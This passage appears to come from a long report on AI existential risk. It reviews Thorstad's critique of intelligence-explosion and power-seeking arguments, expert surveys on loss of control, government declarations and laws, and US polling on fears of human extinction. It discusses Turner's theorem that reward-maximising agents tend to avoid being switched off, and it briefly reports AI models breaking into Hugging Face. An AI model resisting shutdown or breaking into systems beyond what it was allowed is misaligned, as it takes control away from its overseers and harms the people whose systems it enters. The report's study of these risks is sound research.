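Bales and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of this argument, think the growth premise is less outlandish than it looks. Each gain in intelligence could take years to produce the next, and the process would have to continue only until machines were far more intelligent than us. Their own objection is to the claim that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence brings a 10 per cent gain in design ability, which makes sense only if intelligence can be measured in units, as weight can. If we can only rank minds, as we rank runners by finishing order, "10 per cent more intelligent" means nothing.

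Progress since 2024 has weakened part of Thorstad's case. He invited his opponents to name a measure of AI performance that grows exponentially, and the length of task that AI agents can complete is one candidate. If it keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow a thousandfold in about six years. He also argued that machines would run out of ideas just as people do, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than the researcher. But Axios reported that in September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. AI can evidently find ideas that human researchers missed. This does not show that the gains will keep compounding, and bottlenecks could still slow them.

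If Thorstad is right about growth, the danger remains possible but is harder to argue for, because people and rival projects would have more time to react. He also says that anyone who expects less powerful machines must show in detail how hacking, money and influence could together end humanity. Even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of ending humanity.

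Thorstad's later paper on power-seeking also challenges a mathematical argument. In 2021 Alexander Turner and others proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards, an agent does best by keeping its options open. For example, a patient agent might have to choose between being switched off, which leaves it in one state for ever, and entering a room where it can settle in any of nine other states. Assigning ten different rewards to the ten states at random puts the highest one in the room nine times out of ten, so most such agents would avoid being switched off.

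In reply, Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large collection of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states, the best reward will be there about 91 per cent of the time, so most agents would go there and the danger would be easy to remove. A clever agent might realise that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the original theorem doesn't show that it would avoid being switched off.

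This is a good objection to the theorem, but it has less force against experiments on real systems, which don't depend on counting possible rewards.

Nobody appears to have published a poll of philosophers on AI existential risk. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, the best-known poll of the profession, included a question on whether future AI systems could be conscious, but none on whether they could end humanity. Individual philosophers have drawn different conclusions from the same criticisms. In an abstract for MINT's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kirk-Giannini acknowledged that several philosophers had challenged the foundations of the traditional argument, but still found "cause for serious concern".

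A poll of philosophers would be better evidence of how sound the reasoning is than of how likely disaster is. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) observes that philosophers are often poorly placed to answer empirical questions about future technology. He focuses instead on what it would mean for AI to gain power and people to lose it.

### What American security experts fear

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, put such empirical questions to people who had worked on national security. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 respondents, 87 per cent of whom had served in the US government. They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, just before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

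The result the institute publicised most was that 61 per cent put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the economic and strategic benefits of American leadership in AI. The survey defined a catastrophe as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. By comparison, the World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

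The 61 per cent is based on only 56 people, who gave definite answers to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put both in the same range, and 22 put the risk in a lower one. The nine may not have thought the risk too high, because someone who estimates it at 2 per cent and would accept 4 per cent falls in the same range for both. Even a low estimate can exceed a person's limit. About a third of those who answered the question about limits would accept only a risk of less than 1 per cent, so an estimate of 2 per cent would be above their limit.

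Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked about losing control of AI and about extinction. The 40 per cent figure in the table comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's online summary.

| Outcome | What respondents thought |
|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median probability of 33%, with the middle half of answers between 15% and 75% |
| AI causes more than 10 million deaths before 2050 | 40% of respondents gave it at least a 5% chance, and 26% at least a 10% chance |
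| AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most gave it less than a 1% chance |

Many respondents must therefore think that people could lose control of AI and survive. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), wrongly states that 33 per cent of respondents expected AI to escape human control. The figure was the median probability that respondents gave for this.

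When respondents ranked threats to American national security, 72 per cent put misuse by adversaries, such as biological or cyber weapons made with AI, in their top three. Automated disinformation followed with 51 per cent. Security weaknesses in AI systems tied with people gradually ceding agency to AI, at 39 per cent each. People asked about national security tend to think of enemies, so they might rank a danger to every country higher if asked about threats to humanity.

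Their main worry about military AI was close to Wiener's. Sixty-two per cent listed AI speeding up decisions until human commanders could not keep up as one of the three greatest risks. Ninety-six per cent wanted people to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," said one respondent, who thought the government was badly behind.

The institute invited 350 people, whom it found mainly through professional contacts, and had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. These factors probably made the sample more worried than security experts in general, which makes its low estimates of the chance of extinction more striking. However, the estimates cover only 50 years and leave out permanent disempowerment.

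Foreign-policy experts also worried that governments would not keep up with AI. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, about the world in 2035. More than 80 per cent of respondents expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5 per cent thought that regulators and courts would keep pace with the technology. More than 70 per cent named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. Their top concerns included lost jobs, the erosion of democracy and AI companies gaining power over the governments that are supposed to regulate them. Brandt and Segal report no question about extinction.

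### From science fiction to summit declarations

In October 2016 a White House committee described an intelligence explosion that might leave people extinct in its report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It noted that science fiction writers had long imagined such an event, and concluded that these fears "should have little impact on current policy". The committee thought general AI was at least decades away. It also argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified, by dealing with existing safety and security problems and paying for research.

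Governments were treating the subject much more seriously by November 2023, when the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and of problems in keeping AI under control and in line with human intentions. It did not mention extinction. The signatories agreed to study the risks together and to keep meeting, but accepted no legal limits on AI.

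The International AI Safety Reports grew out of that meeting. In the first full report, published in January 2025, Bengio and his colleagues broadly agreed that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control. They wrote that experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The report contained no policy recommendations, so a government could welcome it without committing to act.

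Governments did not express steadily more alarm. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's name for all AI, including systems nowhere near superhuman. The title alone therefore doesn't show that the administration had accepted the central idea of the argument for existential risk. The accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic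 and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed.

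Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). He has no power to make them agree to one.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closest to the traditional fear. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), from Burnham's office, describes his warning that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, the possibility the White House committee had set aside ten years earlier. He wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and independent checks when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*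 (December 2026) reports that he wants international principles before a British AI law.

### Binding rules

The European Union has gone further than any of these statements. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, legally requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The preamble lists loss of control among the possible risks, in words taken almost directly from the Bletchley Declaration. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for these models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not forbid companies to build a superintelligence.

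A California law signed in September 2025 covers models that evade their developers' control. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below extinction, so legislators can require precautions against loss of control without taking a view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

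Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved wording in July 2026 that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. A committee vote does not make law, and the rule would cover only one way AI could cause a disaster.

### Why the United States rejected a pause

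On the day Coxon resigned, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained why the government would not stop AI development. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by Axios). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. Cade had predicted in 1966 that governments would reason this way about superhuman machines.

The Pentagon had given a similar reason in January, when it judged in its AI strategy that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Tkeshelashvili et al.). Defence officials did not deny that AI might pursue the wrong goals, but they thought falling behind would be worse.

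Bessent's argument is strong against the United States pausing alone, if American officials are right about China's intentions. It does not rule out a pause that both countries accept, and a machine that neither could control would threaten them both. Each would need a way to check that the other had stopped. The experts in Brandt and Segal's survey thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules on AI, though Brandt and Segal call it "a dim prospect".

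## How public opinion moved, 2015 to 2026

In the spring of 2026, 45 per cent of Americans said they were concerned that AI would end the human race. That was more than in late 2024, but about the same as in the spring of 2023. By September 2026 liberals were much more worried than they had been in 2023, and conservatives were not. In several polls that month, large majorities saw a danger to humanity, but the questions differed from those in earlier polls, so the results can't show how much opinion had changed.

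### Questions asked more than once

Pollsters can measure a change in opinion only by asking the same question again in much the same way. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, notes that they rarely do this for AI.

Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015, and again in January 2023, how worried they were that intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44 to 55 per cent. The polls were eight years apart, so they don't show when the change happened. The pause letter and the extinction statement can't have caused it, because both came out later in 2023, but ChatGPT had already been available for about two months at the time of the second poll.

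The polling company YouGov has asked more often. It asks how concerned people are that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March to April 2026 | 45% |

The 2024 result comes from MarketingProfs, both 2025 figures from YouGov (2025), and the latest from YouGov (2026). A poll of this kind has a sample of about 1,100 people and a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a difference between two polls could easily be due to chance unless it is nearly six points or more. The rise from 36 to 45 per cent is well above that threshold, while the rise from 37 to 43 per cent in the spring of 2025 only just reaches it. The one-point difference between 2023 and 2026 is too small to show a change in opinion. The April 2023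 figure also comes from a quick daily poll with a much larger sample, so comparisons with it are a little less reliable.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent that month, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be chance, even in a subgroup of a few hundred people, but two dates aren't enough to tell how much of it came before the September warnings from AI researchers.

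Democrats and Republicans already differed in February 2026, when YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. Forty-six per cent of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37 per cent of Republicans. Among all adults, the figure was 41 per cent, compared with 45 per cent who were concerned about AI a month later. The February figure should have been at least as high, since AI is a technology. The gap is small enough to be chance, but naming a particular danger may also have raised the later figure, as it seems to have done in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

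Americans also became gloomier about AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In YouGov's surveys, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent the following June, and was 46 per cent in the spring of 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. Gallup (2026), which asked about the next ten years, found a smaller rise, from 73 to 79 per cent. People who resent AI because of its effect on work may be more likely to tell pollsters they are concerned about extinction, so fear about jobs could account for some of the rise in that concern.

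### Why the headline figures differ

In 2026, other pollsters asked Americans their own questions about the end of humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll that Public First conducted for Politico a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) at the end of September.

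| Poll | Date in 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April | They are concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | 13 to 15 September | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

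All four figures could be true of the same people on the same day. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent might be concerned that AI could "potentially" threaten human survival, call the risk moderate, and still deny that extinction is likely. A graph that joined the figures could therefore mislead, because it would show fear falling sharply in the spring and nearly tripling by the autumn.

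The word "concerned" adds to the confusion. Some people answer based on how likely they think the disaster is, and others based on how bad it would be. A person who thinks AI has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone could reasonably answer "very concerned" or "not very concerned".

The answer options also affect the results. YouGov offered "not sure", and 18 per cent chose it, while about 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out those who were unsure raises YouGov's figure from 45 to 54 per cent, which removes about a third of the gap between the two polls. Politico's 63 per cent includes the 26 per cent of respondents who called the risk moderate. Counting only those who called it significant or "almost certain" would lower the figure to 37 per cent.

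Polls on the speed of AI development are also hard to compare. In May, 71 per cent of Americans told YouGov and The Economist that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In late September, a poll for the Associated Press found 64 per cent. Americans are unlikely to have become more relaxed about the pace of AI over the summer, when AI agents broke into a company and researchers resigned in protest. The two polls used different samples and probably different wording, either of which could explain the gap.

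Support for stopping development also depends on which alternatives pollsters offer. When Politico's pollsters offered a choice between pausing and carrying on, 48 per cent wanted a pause and 31 per cent did not. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 per cent chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans also want to slow AI development but not stop it. In June, respondents to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) preferred required safeguards to either a ban or no regulation. The institute campaigns for regulation, but it paired most of its policy options with the strongest objection to them.

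Poll results are more consistent on who is worried and what worries them. In Politico's poll, 70 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity from AI, as did 60 per cent of Donald Trump's voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider partisan gap on the risks of AI in general, which 53 per cent of Democrats called very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans.

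In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. So the 73 per cent who were concerned about human survival had not all accepted the argument about machines that resist correction. Many may have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments.

### How high people rank the danger

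Far more people say the end of humanity worries them than treat it as a pressing issue. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25 per cent of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as an important issue, which leaves about 2 per cent who thought extinction likely and ranked AI highly. Roughly two-thirds of those who ranked AI highly therefore did not expect extinction and must have had other reasons. These figures are rough, because rounding makes a large difference to a group of 2 per cent.

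It is hard to believe that a quarter of voters literally expect humanity to die out yet care more about other issues. The question, as Jain reports it, had no deadline, so some respondents may have been thinking of the distant future. Others may have been expressing a general dislike of AI. Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought even a far smaller AI disaster by 2050 was unlikely, which does not suggest that the public expects extinction.

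People may also ignore a danger because they see no way to reduce it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report the Associated Press poll and interview Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota. His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also brought up the film *The Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Voting offers little help, since about four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI.

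AI ranked lower still when YouGov (2025) asked Americans in August 2025 to pick up to three things most likely to wipe out humanity.

| Cause | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% | 56% | 12% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 35% | 19% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% | 19% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 12% | 18% |

Toby Ord had ranked these dangers very differently, with AI first and asteroids far below it. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose AI, the reverse of the pattern in the 2026 polls. People's answers depend partly on what else is on the list. With only three choices, many Democrats may have used one on climate change and had none left for AI.

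In the spring of 2026 YouGov also asked about 15 other possible effects of AI, and more people were very concerned about each of them than about the end of the human race (18 per cent). Sixty-three per cent were very concerned about fake video and audio, 57 per cent about a decline in human oversight of decisions, and 37 per cent about the reinforcement of social biases, the lowest figure of the 15.

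Americans do give high priority to keeping control of AI when a pollster raises it. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the Treasury secretary's reason for refusing to pause AI development. But respondents rated each aim separately, so they didn't have to choose between safety and competing with China.

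### Outside the United States

Comparable evidence from other countries is scarce. In an April 2026 survey of 2,000 people in the United Kingdom, 41 per cent said they were afraid of AI, 48 per cent said they would rather avoid technologies based on it, and 24 per cent thought it was positive for humanity (King's College London, 2026). None of these answers mentions extinction, and people can fear AI for other reasons, such as fraud or unemployment. In September, in the same week as the warnings from American researchers, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that worry was growing in the United Kingdom too.

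People in Asia may see AI quite differently from Americans. In the World Risk Poll, a 2019 survey of 142 countries, 47 per cent of North Americans thought AI would mostly do harm over the next 20 years, compared with 11 per cent of people in East Asia. The survey predates ChatGPT and was not about human extinction, but it is a reason not to treat American opinion as a guide to world opinion.

### Better machines or more publicity

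People could have become more worried because AI became more capable or because they heard more warnings about it, but the timing suggests that capability was not the only cause. YouGov's figure was 46 per cent in April 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release and the pause letter. Over the next year and a half, concern fell to 36 per cent even though AI kept improving. If people had been reacting only to capability, concern should have risen.

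Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) continues another long series, on whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, then stayed at about half for the next two years while AI kept improving. ChatGPT spread around the world and the two famous open letters appeared during those eight months, so either could explain the jump.

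Many Americans had also not noticed how capable AI was becoming. In spring 2026, YouGov found that 26 per cent thought AI was already better than professionals at scientific research, and only 28 per cent thought it would be in ten years. About a month later, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that had stood since 1946. People who expected almost no progress in a decade are unlikely to have become afraid by following AI closely.

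Familiarity with AI was linked to both optimism and fear. In June 2025, 51 per cent of Americans who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, about twice the share among all adults. Yet in late 2024, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI feared that it would end the human race, compared with 36 per cent of others. These figures don't show whether familiarity changed people's views, because people who like AI use it more, and people who fear it may read more about it.

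The split between liberals and conservatives is also hard to explain by AI's capabilities alone. Both groups could use the same chatbots and read about the break-in at Hugging Face, but only liberals became more worried. Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, as The Express Tribune notes, and many people take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they support. This suggests that who delivers a message matters as well as how often people hear it.

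Few pollsters asked the same question before and after the warnings of September 2026, so the effect of the publicity is hard to measure. Quinnipiac did, and found afterwards that 53 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Either the publicity had less effect than the headlines implied, or it changed what people thought about human survival but not their expectations for their own lives.

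About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26 per cent thought the leaders were trying to make their products seem more powerful. Yet 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These views are compatible, since people may believe executives they distrust when they say something that seems to reflect badly on their own products.

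The effects of AI capability and publicity on public opinion are difficult to separate, partly because new capabilities generate publicity. OpenAI's models had to be capable of breaking into a company before newspapers could report that they had done so, and Coxon resigned because of what he thought AI would soon be able to do. A pollster would have to ask the same question every week or so and compare the answers with the dates of model releases and the number of news stories. The pollster could then test the effect of capability when a powerful model attracted little coverage, and the effect of publicity when coverage surged without a new model or incident.

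Questioning the same people repeatedly would also help, because a new sample can differ from the last one even if nobody has changed their mind. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked largely the same Americans the same core questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July. Another round after September could show whether people who had followed the warnings changed their views more than people who had not. Even then, people who follow AI news may already have been inclined to believe different things from people who don't.

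### What happens when people hear the argument

Experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning what people read. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about the harm it was already doing or the good it might do. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it. Publicity can therefore change opinion without any change in the technology, at least immediately after people read it.

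The argument about extinction may still be less persuasive than other arguments about AI. In a test of several messages about AI on 1,063 people, the message about existential risk changed opinions least. Perhaps people had already heard the argument, or found nearer dangers easier to believe. Reading short texts also did little to change the opinions of the AI experts in Field's survey.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such headlines make people less worried about present harms, as the Distraction Argument holds. Participants who read the catastrophic headlines remained as worried about present harms as before, and people in every group worried about those harms much more than about catastrophe. This is good evidence that the public can worry about more than one kind of danger at a time.

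The experiment on newspaper readers is weaker evidence about governments and companies. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about biased software, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose what they inspect. The experiment can't show whether officials who hear more about extinction would move some of those inspectors away from present harms.
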